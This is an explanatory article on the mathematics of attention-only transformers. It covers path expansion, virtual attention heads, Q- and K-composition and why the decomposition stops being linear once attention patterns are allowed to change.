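# Path expansion of attention-only transformers, and why it stops being linear when heads shape each other's queries and keys

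## What an attention-only transformer computes

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, produces a score for each token that could come next. It alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position separately. An attention-only transformer leaves out the MLPs. Researchers train such models because they can write out the whole computation as algebra.

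*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the standard treatment of attention-only transformers. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights and internal activity produce its outputs. Its main technique, path expansion, rewrites the model as a sum of separate routes from the input tokens to the output. Each route is linear in the tokens as long as the attention patterns, the weights that set how much each position receives from each other position, are held fixed. In a model with two or more layers, a change upstream also changes the attention patterns in later layers, because the earlier layers help to set them.

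### From tokens to vectors and back

*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) uses the four tokens "The quick brown fox" to explain GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 is not attention-only because it also has MLPs, so this example uses only its sizes. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and "The" is number 464. Each token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list of 50,257 entries that are all zero except for a one at the token's number.

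The embedding matrix W_E turns each one-hot vector into a vector of 768 numbers. The four tokens give four such vectors, x_1 to x_4, and x stands for the whole stack. Each later component adds to the vector at each position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U multiplies the vector at each position to give 50,257 numbers called logits, one per token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. The logits at the position of "fox" are the model's prediction for the fifth token.

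In a transformer with no layers, the logits at each position are W_U W_E t, where t is the one-hot vector for the current token. The logits depend only on that token, so the best the model can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack".

The residual stream does no processing of its own. Components only add to it, so a vector that one component writes stays there until another adds its negative. Components that write in different directions need not interfere with each other, and there is plenty of room for this, since an attention head in GPT-2 works with only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions at a time.

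### One attention head, step by step

Attention heads are the units that make up an attention layer, and GPT-2 has twelve in each. A head has four weight matrices of its own. Three of them compress the residual vector at each position i to 64 numbers:

q_i = W_Q x_i (the query), k_i = W_K x_i (the key), v_i = W_V x_i (the value).

The head then compares the position that receives information, called the destination, with the position that supplies it, called the source. The attention score for destination i and source j is the dot product of q_i and k_j, a single number that can be positive or negative. Implementations usually divide it by the square root of the head's dimension (here 8), and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps that factor in the formula. Elhage and colleagues omit it, which is harmless because the constant can be included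 in the weights.

A language model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens to do it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to set the attention score to minus infinity wherever the source token comes after the destination token.

Softmax turns the scores for each destination into weights. It takes the exponential of every score and divides by the sum of these exponentials, so the weights are never negative and add up to one. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero. Suppose the scores for "fox" are 0 against "The", 1 against "quick", 2 against "brown" and 0 against "fox" itself. The exponentials are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which add up to about 12.1, so the weights are roughly 0.08, 0.22, 0.61 and 0.08. These four weights are the row for "fox" in the attention pattern A, a table with one row per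 destination and one column per source.

Attention scores are computed directly from the model's weights and the residual stream, and they behave fairly simply. The softmax then turns these scores into the attention pattern, where each attention weight depends on every score in its row.

Finally, the head averages the value vectors with these weights and uses its fourth matrix, W_O, to expand the resulting 64 numbers back to 768. It adds this vector to the residual stream at the destination. "Brown" has 61 per cent of the weight in what the head moves to "fox", but its share of the result may be different, because value vectors can differ a lot in length.

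### The same head in two matrices

Queries, keys and values are convenient for computing a head's output, but they make the head harder to understand because only two products of its weight matrices affect the result. The score is (W_Q x_i)ᵀ(W_K x_j), which equals x_iᵀ W_QK x_j with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. Any other pair of query and key matrices with the same product would give the same scores. Likewise, a source vector x_j passes through W_V and then W_O, so the single matrix W_OV = W_O W_V can replace both. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, describes the QK matrix as determining where a head attends and the OV matrix as determining what it transmits.

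W_QK and W_OV are both 768 by 768, but their rank is at most 64 because the factors of each share an inner dimension of 64. In practice, people run the model with the factors kept separate, since W_OV written out in full has about 590,000 entries, while its two factors have about 98,000 together.

In this form, the output of a head at position i is

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j,

and for the whole stack of positions Elhage and colleagues write

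h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x, with A = softmax(xᵀ W_QK x).

The tensor product symbol ⊗ here means that two matrices act on different sides of the same array. The array x has a row for each position and a column for each of the 768 dimensions. A mixes the rows, which moves information between positions. W_OV applies the same transformation to each row separately. Applying A or W_OV first gives the same result.

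The compact formula follows from the steps above once each of them has the same shape. Computing values is Id ⊗ W_V, where Id is the identity, because this step leaves the positions alone. Averaging across positions is A ⊗ Id, since it leaves the dimensions alone, and the output step is Id ⊗ W_O. Tensor products multiply side by side, (A ⊗ W)(B ⊗ V) = AB ⊗ WV, so the three steps in sequence give

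(Id ⊗ W_O)(A ⊗ Id)(Id ⊗ W_V) = A ⊗ W_O W_V.

The attention pattern A is the only factor that acts across positions. As Taylor points out, it is therefore the only part of the network that can move data between tokens.

### Heads in a layer add up

Descriptions of transformers usually have the heads of a layer lay their results end to end, after which one large output matrix multiplies the long vector. This looks as though the matrix might blend the heads. It doesn't. Cut the large matrix into blocks, one per head, and the product becomes a sum in which each block multiplies its own head's result. A layer of attention therefore takes x to

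x + Σ_h (A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) x,

with one term for each head h. Every head in the layer works from the same x, and none of them receives the output of another.

This identity is exact, and it holds in current models apart from rounding. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that in eight models, from GPT-2 small to the four-billion-parameter Qwen3, the separate head outputs sum to the layer's attention output within a relative error of 6 × 10⁻⁷. Gemma-3, one of the families tested, normalises the sum before adding it to the residual stream, so its heads' contributions still add up but share a scaling factor that depends on all of them.

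A very small trained model makes the addition visible. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models with an eight-dimensional residual stream, without MLPs or normalisation, on one puzzle. The input contains two names and then one of them again, as in "John Mary John", between marker tokens, and the model must give the name that occurred once. With six possible names, a model without layers can only guess, at about 17 per cent each. A single layer with a single head narrows the choice to the two names in the prompt and gives each a probability of about one half. A second head in the same layer brings accuracy to 100 per cent. (There are only sixty possible inputs and the model trained on all of them, so this is evidence about what two heads can compute, not about generalisation.)

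Adhikari then split the final residual vector into the contributions of the two heads. One head contributes roughly the right name plus the wrong name, and the other contributes roughly the right name minus the wrong name. Adding these contributions cancels the wrong name and doubles the right one. Adhikari notes that the split is less clean in practice, because the second head's output also points partly along the right name alone and along the sum of the two names.

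### Linear with the pattern fixed, and only then

If A is fixed, the head h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x is linear, so doubling x doubles the output, and adding two inputs adds their outputs. But the head is not linear overall, because A is also computed from x, by applying the softmax to a score that contains x twice.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the head gives "brown" a weight of 0.61. Suppose that the vector at "brown", after W_OV and W_U, would add 3 to the logit for "jumps" at full weight, and that the vectors at the other three positions would add nothing. The head then contributes 0.61 × 3 = 1.83. If every vector in x doubles and A stays fixed, the contribution doubles to 3.66. If the head recomputes A, each score quadruples because both the query and the key have doubled. The scores become 0, 4, 8 and 0, the weight on "brown" rises to 0.98, and the contribution is about 5.9.

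Elhage and colleagues fix the attention patterns by running the model twice. The first run records every head's pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. With these frozen attention patterns, the logits are a linear function of the tokens at any depth, as long as the model's only layers are attention layers.

The frozen model matches the real one on the prompt that supplied its attention patterns. It may not match on other prompts, and in Adhikari's puzzle it probably wouldn't. The second head there attends partly to the name that occurs once, which is second in "John Mary John" and first in "John Mary Mary", so its pattern has to change with the input. A pattern recorded on the first sequence and applied to the second would put that weight on the wrong name.

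### What the simplified model leaves out

Elhage and colleagues leave out the MLPs, the only omission they call dramatic. An MLP multiplies the residual vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number and multiplies by a second matrix. Freezing the attention patterns leaves that function nonlinear, so it does not make a transformer with MLPs linear. MLPs also hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Because many heads interact with MLPs, Elhage and colleagues expect that less than one third of the parameters can be understood without them.

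Their other omissions are milder:

- Biases are constant vectors that a layer adds. One can imitate them exactly with an extra dimension that always equals one.
- Layer normalisation rescales each residual vector before a layer uses it. Most of the operation is fixed and merges into the neighbouring matrices. The remainder, a division by the spread of the vector's entries, depends on the input. (It would have cancelled the doubling in the example above.) It multiplies a whole vector by one number, so contributions that pass through the same normalisation keep their proportions, but contributions that pass through different ones become hard to compare. For a frozen model with normalisation to be linear, one has to hold these factors fixed too.
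- Position needs some mechanism, because without one a first-layer score depends only on which two tokens it compares. The models of Elhage and colleagues add position signals just before computing queries and keys, so the signals never enter the residual stream. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the stream at the start. The formulas leave all this out for brevity, but the models need it: when Adhikari trained the two-head model without position vectors, accuracy fell to about 70 per cent.

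Attention itself has also changed in current architectures. In their survey, Barez and colleagues mention grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and a DeepSeek variant that compresses them. They still write the residual stream as a sum and leave normalisation out of their notation, as Elhage and colleagues did five years earlier.

An attention-only model is worth studying partly because its algebra is exact and partly because some of what it reveals carries over to full transformers. In a full transformer, the heads still add to a shared residual stream and can still act on one another directly, without an MLP in between. Elhage and colleagues report that large models contain circuits made almost entirely of attention heads, some with the same design as those in their two-layer models. That seems a good enough reason to treat attention-only results as a guide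 to what heads can do together, though hardly as a measure of how much of a large model they account for.

### Ablation, clean prompts and corrupted prompts

The algebra lists the terms in the sum. To find out which of them matter on actual text, researchers intervene on the model while it runs. Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, its average over a dataset, or its value on another prompt. The last option requires a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt that differs in a chosen respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, pair "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in", changing only the landmark.

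Zeros are the easiest replacement for a head's output, but according to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), they are typically unlike anything the network produced in training. In a one-layer attention-only model, zeroing a head subtracts exactly that head's term from the logits, because no other head receives its output. In a two-layer model, zeroing a first-layer head also changes the vectors from which second-layer heads compute their queries and keys.

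## Multiplying out the layers into a sum of paths

An attention layer adds the outputs of its heads to the vectors that enter it. In the notation above, it multiplies x by

Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h,

where Id stands for the residual stream passing the layer unchanged. A model with several layers is a product of such brackets, with the unembedding on the left and the embedding on the right. Elhage and colleagues multiply the brackets out, just as (1 + a)(1 + b) becomes 1 + a + b + ab. Each term of the resulting sum is a path, one route from the input tokens to the logits.

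### No layers, then one

Let t now be the whole stack of one-hot vectors, one per position. Without attention layers there is nothing to expand, and the logits are

(Id ⊗ W_U)(Id ⊗ W_E) t = (Id ⊗ W_U W_E) t.

The Id in front of W_U W_E means that nothing moves between positions. With one layer, the product has a bracket in the middle:

(Id ⊗ W_U)(Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h)(Id ⊗ W_E) t = (Id ⊗ W_U W_E) t + Σ_h (A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E) t.

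The term without a head is the direct path, which has the same form as the whole zero-layer model. Its trained weights will differ, though, because the heads also capture some of the bigram statistics, and the direct path covers the rest.

Each head adds one more term. The matrix W_U W_OV^h W_E has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and its entries give the effect of each source token on each logit when the head attends fully to that token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so looking up individual entries is easy but reading the whole matrix is impractical.

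A small enough vocabulary makes it readable. The tutorial *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* describes a one-layer, one-head model that learned to output the largest of two to six integers between 0 and 63. Its expansion has two terms. The direct path depends only on the last integer, so it can't find the maximum by itself. In the head's term, the pattern at the last position puts most weight on the largest integer in the sequence, and the 64-by-64 matrix W_U W_OV W_E has a bright diagonal, meaning that each integer raises its own logit most. The head finds the largest number and copies it. (The corresponding table of attention scores made no sense until the tutorial's author added the position vectors to the embeddings.)

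The form of a head's term also limits what the head can express. The pattern relates a source token to a destination token, and the other matrix relates the source token to an output token, but nothing in the term relates all three. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head that attends back to "keep" and makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They found many errors of this kind in the weights of their one-layer models.

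### Two layers and 169 paths

With two layers there are two brackets to multiply. Writing h1 for a head in the first layer and h2 for a head in the second, the product is

(Id ⊗ W_U)(Id + Σ_h2 A^h2 ⊗ W_OV^h2)(Id + Σ_h1 A^h1 ⊗ W_OV^h1)(Id ⊗ W_E) t.

The second layer is written to the left of the first because it acts later. Choosing one item from each bracket in every possible way gives the following terms, each of which multiplies t. The counts are for twelve heads per layer, the usual number in the models of Elhage and colleagues.

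| Path | Term | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | Id ⊗ W_U W_E | 1 |
| Through one head h, in either layer | A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E | 24 |
| Through h1 and then h2 | (A^h2 A^h1) ⊗ W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E | 144 |

The total is 169, or 13 × 13, because a path has thirteen options at each layer, which are the twelve heads or none of them. A three-layer model would have 2,197 paths, and a twelve-layer model about 23 trillion. Taylor concludes that the expansion is useful only if a fairly small number of terms account for most of the output.

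Each head uses only a small part of the residual stream, which gives some reason to hope for this. But in GPT-2, a layer's twelve heads of 64 dimensions add up to 768, the full width of the stream. Taylor points out that if each head makes substantial use of its share, a fair number of heads in one layer must interact with heads in the layer before. Finding out which terms matter therefore requires measurement.

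### Why two heads in a row act like one

The 144 paths through two heads come from V-composition, in which the output of an earlier head enters the values of a later one. Multiplying the two heads' operations gives

(A^h2 ⊗ W_OV^h2)(A^h1 ⊗ W_OV^h1) = (A^h2 A^h1) ⊗ (W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1).

The right-hand side has the same form as a single head, with one matrix that moves information between positions and another that transforms it. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a virtual attention head.

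The product of two heads resembles a single head in more than notation. Each row of an ordinary attention pattern consists of non-negative weights that add up to one, and the product of two such patterns has the same property. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) uses this fact to derive the same sum over paths, and Elhage and colleagues credit that paper as the clearest precedent for their own expansion. The product also gives no weight to later tokens, because neither pattern does. Finally, W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 has rank at most 64, like the matrix of a single head.

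A virtual head has no QK matrix of its own. Its attention pattern is the product of two patterns that the real heads computed separately, so it changes only when one of those changes. Q- and K-composition, where an earlier head's output enters a later head's queries or keys, alter A^h2 itself rather than creating a head-like object. Because of the softmax, the altered pattern can't be written as a product of two simpler ones.

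### Two steps back

Two previous-token heads, one in each layer, make the simplest virtual head. On "The quick brown fox", each of them attends from "fox" to "brown", from "brown" to "quick" and from "quick" to "The". "The" has nothing before it, so let it attend to itself. Multiplying the pattern by itself gives the pattern of the virtual head:

| Destination | Either head alone attends to | The virtual head attends to |
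|---|---|---|
| The | The | The |
| quick | The | The |
| brown | quick | The |
| fox | brown | quick |

The first-layer head copies information about "quick" into the residual stream at "brown". The second-layer head then copies from "brown" to "fox", and some of what it copies originally came from "quick".

Trained heads are less sharp than this. If each head puts 0.9 of its weight on the previous token and 0.1 on the current one, the virtual head's row for "fox" has 0.81 on "quick", 0.18 on "brown" and 0.01 on "fox". The misplaced weight grows from 0.1 in each head to 0.19 in their product.

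The two heads can do this alongside their ordinary work. In an exercise from the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series in which *A Mathematical Framework* appeared, the reader builds such a pair by hand, with a sixteen-dimensional residual stream and four dimensions per head. The first head copies dimensions 0 to 3 of the previous token into dimensions 8 to 11. The second head copies three other dimensions of the previous token, such as 4 to 6, and also dimension 8. At "brown", dimension 8 holds a number that the first head copied from "quick", so "fox" receives seven numbers from "brown" and one from "quick". The product W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 has a single non-zero entry, which corresponds to that one number from "quick". The pair therefore uses seven eighths of its capacity to look one token back and one eighth to look two back.

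Elhage and colleagues think that virtual heads could be valuable in larger models because they use so few resources. A full head has one attention pattern and can copy perhaps 64 dimensions, which is a lot for a task such as passing on whether a text is in the past tense. Virtual heads can be much narrower, and the number of two-head combinations grows with the square of the number of layers. They can also combine more abstract patterns. For example, a head that attends to the previous clause and one that attends to the subject of a clause could together find the subject of the previous clause.

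Their one supporting observation is that they often see heads attending one token back but not heads attending two back. They speculate that virtual heads may already supply whatever is useful from that position. The absence isn't universal, since *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, a blog post with plots from a two-layer attention-only model, compares that model's previous-token head with a similar head that looks two tokens back.

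### Frozen patterns, and two claims about the sum

Every term except the direct path contains at least one attention pattern, and the patterns depend on the input. Elhage and colleagues remove this dependence with a two-run procedure that freezes the patterns. The queries and keys then have no effect on the second run, so multiplying matrices gives its response to any change.

For any input t, if you put the patterns that the model computes on t into the expansion, the sum equals the model's logits. This holds however strongly the patterns vary between inputs, because the derivation only used the rules for multiplying out brackets. In the path theorem of Dong and colleagues, the product of patterns along a path explicitly depends on the input, while the product of weight matrices does not.

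The bookkeeping works only if each term contains the pattern that the head computed from the full residual stream. One cannot cut up the stream and let the head process each piece separately. If x is the embedded input and h1(x) is what a first-layer head adds, then

h2(x + h1(x)) = h2(x) + h2(h1(x))

is false in general, because on the right h2 would compute one pattern from x alone and another from h1(x) alone. Taylor draws an expansion that splits queries and keys as well as values, which gives ten terms for a two-layer model even before one separates the heads, and warns that it is "not technically true as written" because the softmax does not act on each term independently. Taylor still considers the softmax close enough to linear for the expansion to be a useful guide. This seems optimistic for sharp patterns. In the earlier example with invented scores, doubling the vectors raised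 one attention weight from 0.61 to 0.98.

The other claim is that removing a term or changing the input will change the logits by the amount the sum implies. This holds only when the attention patterns stay the same.

Suppose a model has one head in each layer and, again with invented numbers, that the direct path contributes 0.5 to a single logit at a single position, h1 contributes 0.4, h2 contributes 1.0 and the virtual head contributes 0.6, for a total of 2.5. Deleting h1 removes both its own path and the virtual head, so the sum predicts that the logit will drop by 0.4 + 0.6, to 1.5. But suppose h2 attended to a useful position largely because of something h1 wrote there, and without h1 the weight h2 puts on that position falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If h2's own term came entirely from that position, it shrinks from 1.0 to 0.25, and the logit falls to 0.75.

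The sum of paths is correct both before the deletion and after it, when the two remaining terms are 0.5 and 0.25. But the attention pattern used in the second sum can't be worked out from the first.

We can remove only the virtual head by subtracting h1's output from the values of h2 and leaving it in the queries and keys. No attention pattern changes, so the predicted logit of 1.9 is correct. Such predictions can fail when we delete a whole head or change the tokens, because the patterns may change too. In a one-layer model, deleting a head leaves every other pattern unchanged, but swapping a token still changes both t and the patterns.

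Freezing the attention patterns also leaves them unexplained. Attribution graphs, a later family of methods that trace influence between a model's internal features, have often frozen the patterns too. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread describe understanding why models attend where they do as the core remaining problem.

### Measuring the terms by order

Virtual heads are awkward to ablate because they exist only in the expanded equations, so they have no separate output to set to zero, as an ordinary head does. One could compute the expanded model path by path, but this would be very slow, and the time would grow exponentially with the number of layers.

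Frozen patterns allow a shortcut. Elhage and colleagues group the paths by order, meaning the number of heads a path goes through, and measure each group's effect on the loss, the standard measure of prediction error. For a two-layer model the procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Only the embedding reaches the unembedding, so the loss is that of the direct path.
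3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in step 2. Those outputs came from heads that saw only the embedding, so the loss is now that of the direct path plus the 24 single-head terms.
4. Repeat, adding the outputs saved in step 3. The second-layer heads had by then received first-layer outputs in their values, so this run includes the 144 virtual heads and reproduces the full model.

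The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of the terms added in the later run. Each additional layer requires one more run but multiplies the number of paths by thirteen.

Elhage and colleagues measured all the virtual heads together in case each was negligible but the group mattered. In the small two-layer model they tested, the group had a fairly small marginal effect. This fits poorly with the idea that virtual heads make two-back heads unnecessary, at least in this model, since little useful information can be passing through the virtual heads. When they split the single-head terms by layer, they found that the second-layer heads were the ones to study. They caution that virtual heads may well matter more in other models, particularly larger ones.

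Chris Olah, one of the researchers on the project, later reported a bug in the code for a diagram comparing the heads' weight matrices. The original diagram showed almost no composition except between one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads, but the corrected version shows more. The bug affected only that diagram. The measurement by order uses losses from actual runs, so it is probably the better evidence on V-composition.

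One limitation is that the procedure adds the orders in a fixed sequence. Because the loss is not linear in the logits, the virtual heads' marginal effect measures only what they add to the direct path and the single heads. If some virtual heads duplicate what single heads do, the procedure attributes the shared effect to the single heads.

A more important limitation, which Elhage and colleagues stress themselves, is that the result does not measure Q- or K-composition. In step 2, each second-layer head receives only the embedding in its values, but it uses an attention pattern recorded in the normal run, which first-layer heads helped to set. Step 3 then adds the resulting outputs to the stream. If a second-layer head attends to the right place only because a first-layer head wrote information there, the procedure counts the whole benefit as a single-head term of the second layer. This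 happens in this model, whose most important second-layer heads depend on a previous-token head through their keys. A small effect for virtual heads therefore does not mean that the layers work separately. Elhage and colleagues mention that variants of the algorithm could isolate Q- or K-composition.

### Are the paths an ensemble?

Dong and colleagues used the expansion differently, to study attention layers without skip connections, the links that carry each layer's input past it and so create the residual stream. Without these links, the Id in each bracket disappears, and every path must go through one head in every layer. They proved that under certain conditions the vectors at all positions converge extremely fast. Ignoring a constant factor, each layer roughly cubes the vectors' distance from being identical, so a distance of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two.

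Skip connections bring back the shorter paths. In a model with L layers and H heads per layer, the number of paths through exactly l heads is

C(L, l) × H^l,

where C(L, l) is the number of ways to choose l layers out of L. For two layers of twelve heads this gives the 1, 24 and 144 of the table above. Since long paths lose the differences between positions and short ones keep them, Dong and colleagues suggest that a transformer behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks. An ensemble, in machine learning, is a set of separate models whose outputs one combines.

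The theorem does not establish this for trained models with skip connections. For those, Dong and colleagues have an upper bound that they call vacuous and a simple lower bound that shows only that collapse can be avoided. The main evidence is therefore an experiment in which they trained six-layer models with two or three heads per layer on three tasks: memorising random labels for 500 sentences, sorting eight letters, and deciding which of ten points lie on the outer boundary of the set. They then randomly sampled paths of a given length and made predictions from the sum of those paths alone. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks. Longer paths did little better than guessing, and the direct path contained no useful information.

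This is decent evidence that information in these small models mostly reaches the output through few heads. It is weaker evidence that the networks are effectively shallow, for two reasons. First, long paths are numerous (a six-layer model with two heads per layer has 12 paths through one head and 240 through four), so a random sample may miss a benefit that exists only in aggregate. Elhage and colleagues measured their virtual heads as a group because of this possibility. Second, a sixth-layer head computes its attention pattern from the output of the five layers before it. In the expansion, a path through that head alone counts as short because its values pass through one head, but the choice of where to attend may have taken all six layers.

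The paths also can't be removed independently, though the word "ensemble" suggests they can. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the paths are interdependent, because each head takes part in many of them, and that paths can interact through the attention patterns. In the two-layer model with 169 paths, deleting one first-layer head removes 13 of them: its own single-head term and the twelve virtual heads that begin with it. Another 144 paths avoid the deleted head but go through a second-layer head, whose pattern may change. Only the remaining 12 paths, which are the direct path and the single-head terms of the other eleven first-layer heads, are certain to stay the same.

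## How earlier heads enter later queries and keys

The sum of paths treats every attention pattern as given, but one can multiply out the scores that determine a second-layer pattern, much as one does with the logits. This expansion is exact because the softmax is applied only after the scores are computed.

### Expanding the score

Write x0 for the embedded tokens and x1 for the residual stream after the first layer:

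x1 = x0 + Σ_h (A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) x0.

A second-layer head gives destination i and source j the score

x1_iᵀ W_QK x1_j.

With twelve heads in the first layer, the query and the key are each a sum of thirteen parts, one from each head and one from the embedding, so their dot product has 169 terms. Elhage and colleagues write each term as A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. A_q is the attention pattern that moved the query's information to the destination, A_k is the pattern that moved the key's information to the source, and W is the matrix that compares the two. If A_q or A_k is the identity, written Id, the corresponding information was already in the embedding at that position.

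In the last column of the table below, the destination is "fox" and the source is "brown" in "The quick brown fox", and we assume that h and h′ are previous-token heads.

| Composed side | Term | Number | Tokens compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Id ⊗ Id ⊗ W_QK | 1 | "fox" with "brown" |
| Query only | A^h ⊗ Id ⊗ (W_OV^h)ᵀ W_QK | 12 | "brown" with "brown" |
| Key only | Id ⊗ A^h ⊗ W_QK W_OV^h | 12 | "fox" with "quick" |
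| Both | A^h ⊗ A^h′ ⊗ (W_OV^h)ᵀ W_QK W_OV^h′ | 144 | "brown" with "quick" |

These matrices compare embedded vectors. To compare tokens directly, one puts W_Eᵀ in front of W and W_E behind it.

Both brackets here stand for the first layer, one on the query side and one on the key side. In the logit expansion, which also had 169 terms, the two brackets stood for two successive layers. Each second-layer head has its own 169 terms, so the layer has 2,028 in total.

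While a first-layer score depends on just two tokens (position aside), a second-layer score can depend on many more. Written out for one pair of positions, a term with both sides composed is

Σ_m Σ_n A^h_im A^h′_jn (W_OV^h x0_m)ᵀ W_QK (W_OV^h′ x0_n),

where m runs over the positions that h attends to from i, and n over those that h′ attends to from j. The key-only term, which here compares "fox" with the token before "brown", is the kind that induction heads rely on.

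A similar split works in models with MLPs. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) divides the stream into one earlier head's output and everything else, which gives the same four kinds of term for any later head. Ignoring normalisation, this is exact whatever produced the rest of the stream, because the score is linear in each of its two vectors separately. Wang also points out that Q- and K-composition occur together. An earlier head writes at every position, so its output enters both the later head's queries and its keys.

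### Why these terms are not virtual heads

In a virtual head, the two attention patterns meet at an intermediate position and multiply into one, A^h2 A^h1. In a score term, A_q and A_k act at opposite ends of the comparison and never meet. Let S be the table of comparisons between the original tokens, with entries S_mn = x0_mᵀ W x0_n. The term then adds

A_q S A_kᵀ

to the later head's table of scores. A_q mixes the rows of S and A_k mixes its columns.

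An attention score is a number for each pair of positions, whereas a path to the logits produces a vector at each position. A head can't copy its scores to the residual stream, so Q- and K-composition change where the head moves information without changing W_OV, which determines what it moves.

Adhikari draws the same distinction. The softmax is one obstacle to decomposing an altered attention pattern. The scores are another, because they are a sum of 169 different tables, and there is no reason to expect that sum to reduce to the product of two patterns.

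### Two composed sides

Suppose that queries and keys are single numbers instead of 64-dimensional vectors. For one pair of positions, the query is the sum of 1 from the embedding and 2 from a first-layer head, and the key is the sum of 1 from the embedding and 2 from another first-layer head. The score is (1 + 2)(1 + 2) = 9, which expands into four terms, 1, 2, 2 and 4.

| What is left | Query | Key | Score | Cost of the removal |
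|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3 | 3 | 9 | – |
| Composed query part removed | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Composed key part removed | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Both removed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The reductions from removing each part separately add up to 12, but removing both parts together gives a reduction of only 8. The difference of 4 is the cross term, 2 × 2, in which both sides are composed. Either removal deletes this term, so adding the two reductions counts it twice. For any numbers, the sum of the separate reductions minus the joint reduction equals the cross term.

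Building the score up from the embeddings gives a mismatch in the other direction. The score starts at 1, and adding either composed part alone raises it by 2, but adding both raises it by 8, which is more than the two separate gains combined.

Real queries and keys are vectors, so each product is a dot product. The cross term may then be zero even when both composed parts are large. It may also be negative, in which case removing the two parts separately lowers the score by less in total than removing them together. If a single first-layer head supplies both composed parts, deleting that head lowers the score by 8. Removing its output from only the queries or only the keys lowers the score by 6.

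Wang argues that the cross term "adds no channel of its own", because it disappears whenever the earlier head's matrix has no connection to the later head's queries or none to its keys. After dividing by the sizes of the matrices, the two-sided connection is never stronger than the weaker one-sided connection. Across all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small, it is at most 0.35 times as strong as the weaker one. Wang proves the bound for the case where the same head is on both sides, which covers 12 of the 144 terms here, but the same proof works for two different heads.

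That is a good reason not to draw a third kind of arrow in a wiring diagram, but the cross term can still matter on a given prompt, because its size also depends on the vectors that the heads write. In the example above, both one-sided terms are present, as the bound requires, and the cross term is the largest of the four.

### The coupling does not come from softmax

The example with 9, 6, 6 and 8 contains no softmax. All that happens is that one sum multiplies another.

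To see what this means for a whole layer, remove the softmax and let each head use its scores directly as weights, with zero for later tokens. (The model is hypothetical, and normalisation stays out of it as before.) A head's output at position i is then

Σ_j (x_iᵀ W_QK x_j) W_OV x_j.

Each term uses the residual vectors three times, as query, key and value. The attention output is therefore a polynomial of degree 3 in the input, so doubling every vector multiplies that output by eight. The layer also adds its unchanged input, which is a term of degree 1, so the layer as a whole still has degree 3.

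In the second layer, each of the three copies can be a polynomial of degree 3, which gives a maximum degree of 9. Every further layer triples the maximum, so it is 3^L after L layers, or 531,441 after twelve. Particular weights could make the highest terms vanish, but nothing in the architecture forces them to. If the attention patterns are frozen, the two factors that form the score become constants and the degree is 1 at any depth. Taylor explains that multiplying copies of the same object raises it to a power, whereas a frozen attention layer only adds a transformed copy back to the original.

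Taylor's ten terms for a two-layer model, which were only approximate because of the softmax, become exact in this version. One can sort them by how many of the second layer's three inputs come from the first layer:

| Kind of term | Number | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 1 | 1 |
| First layer only | 1 | 3 |
| Second layer, nothing composed | 1 | 3 |
| One of query, key and value composed | 3 | 5 |
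| Two of them composed | 3 | 7 |
| All three composed | 1 | 9 |

Separating the heads raises the number of terms to 26,377. Each of the twelve second-layer heads has 13 choices each for its query, key and value, and another 13 terms skip the second layer. The frozen expansion has 169 terms because only the choice of value varies.

Taylor hopes that the softmax is close enough to linear for the expansion to be a good guide. Even if it were perfectly linear, and the model were an exact sum of terms, most of these terms would involve several first-layer heads at once, so deleting one head would change the contribution of the others. The paths could be treated as separate only if the attention patterns were fixed or the composed query and key terms were found to be negligible.

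### Composition one layer deeper

A head in a third layer reads a stream that contains 169 parts, one for each path through the first two layers. Its score has 169 × 169 = 28,561 terms. One of them is

Id ⊗ A^h2 ⊗ W_QK^h3 W_OV^h2,

in which the second-layer head h2 supplies information to the keys of the third-layer head h3. No first-layer head appears in it. But h2 had to find the position from which it copied that information, and it may have done so through a key that a first-layer head h1 wrote. In that case h1 affects the term through A^h2.

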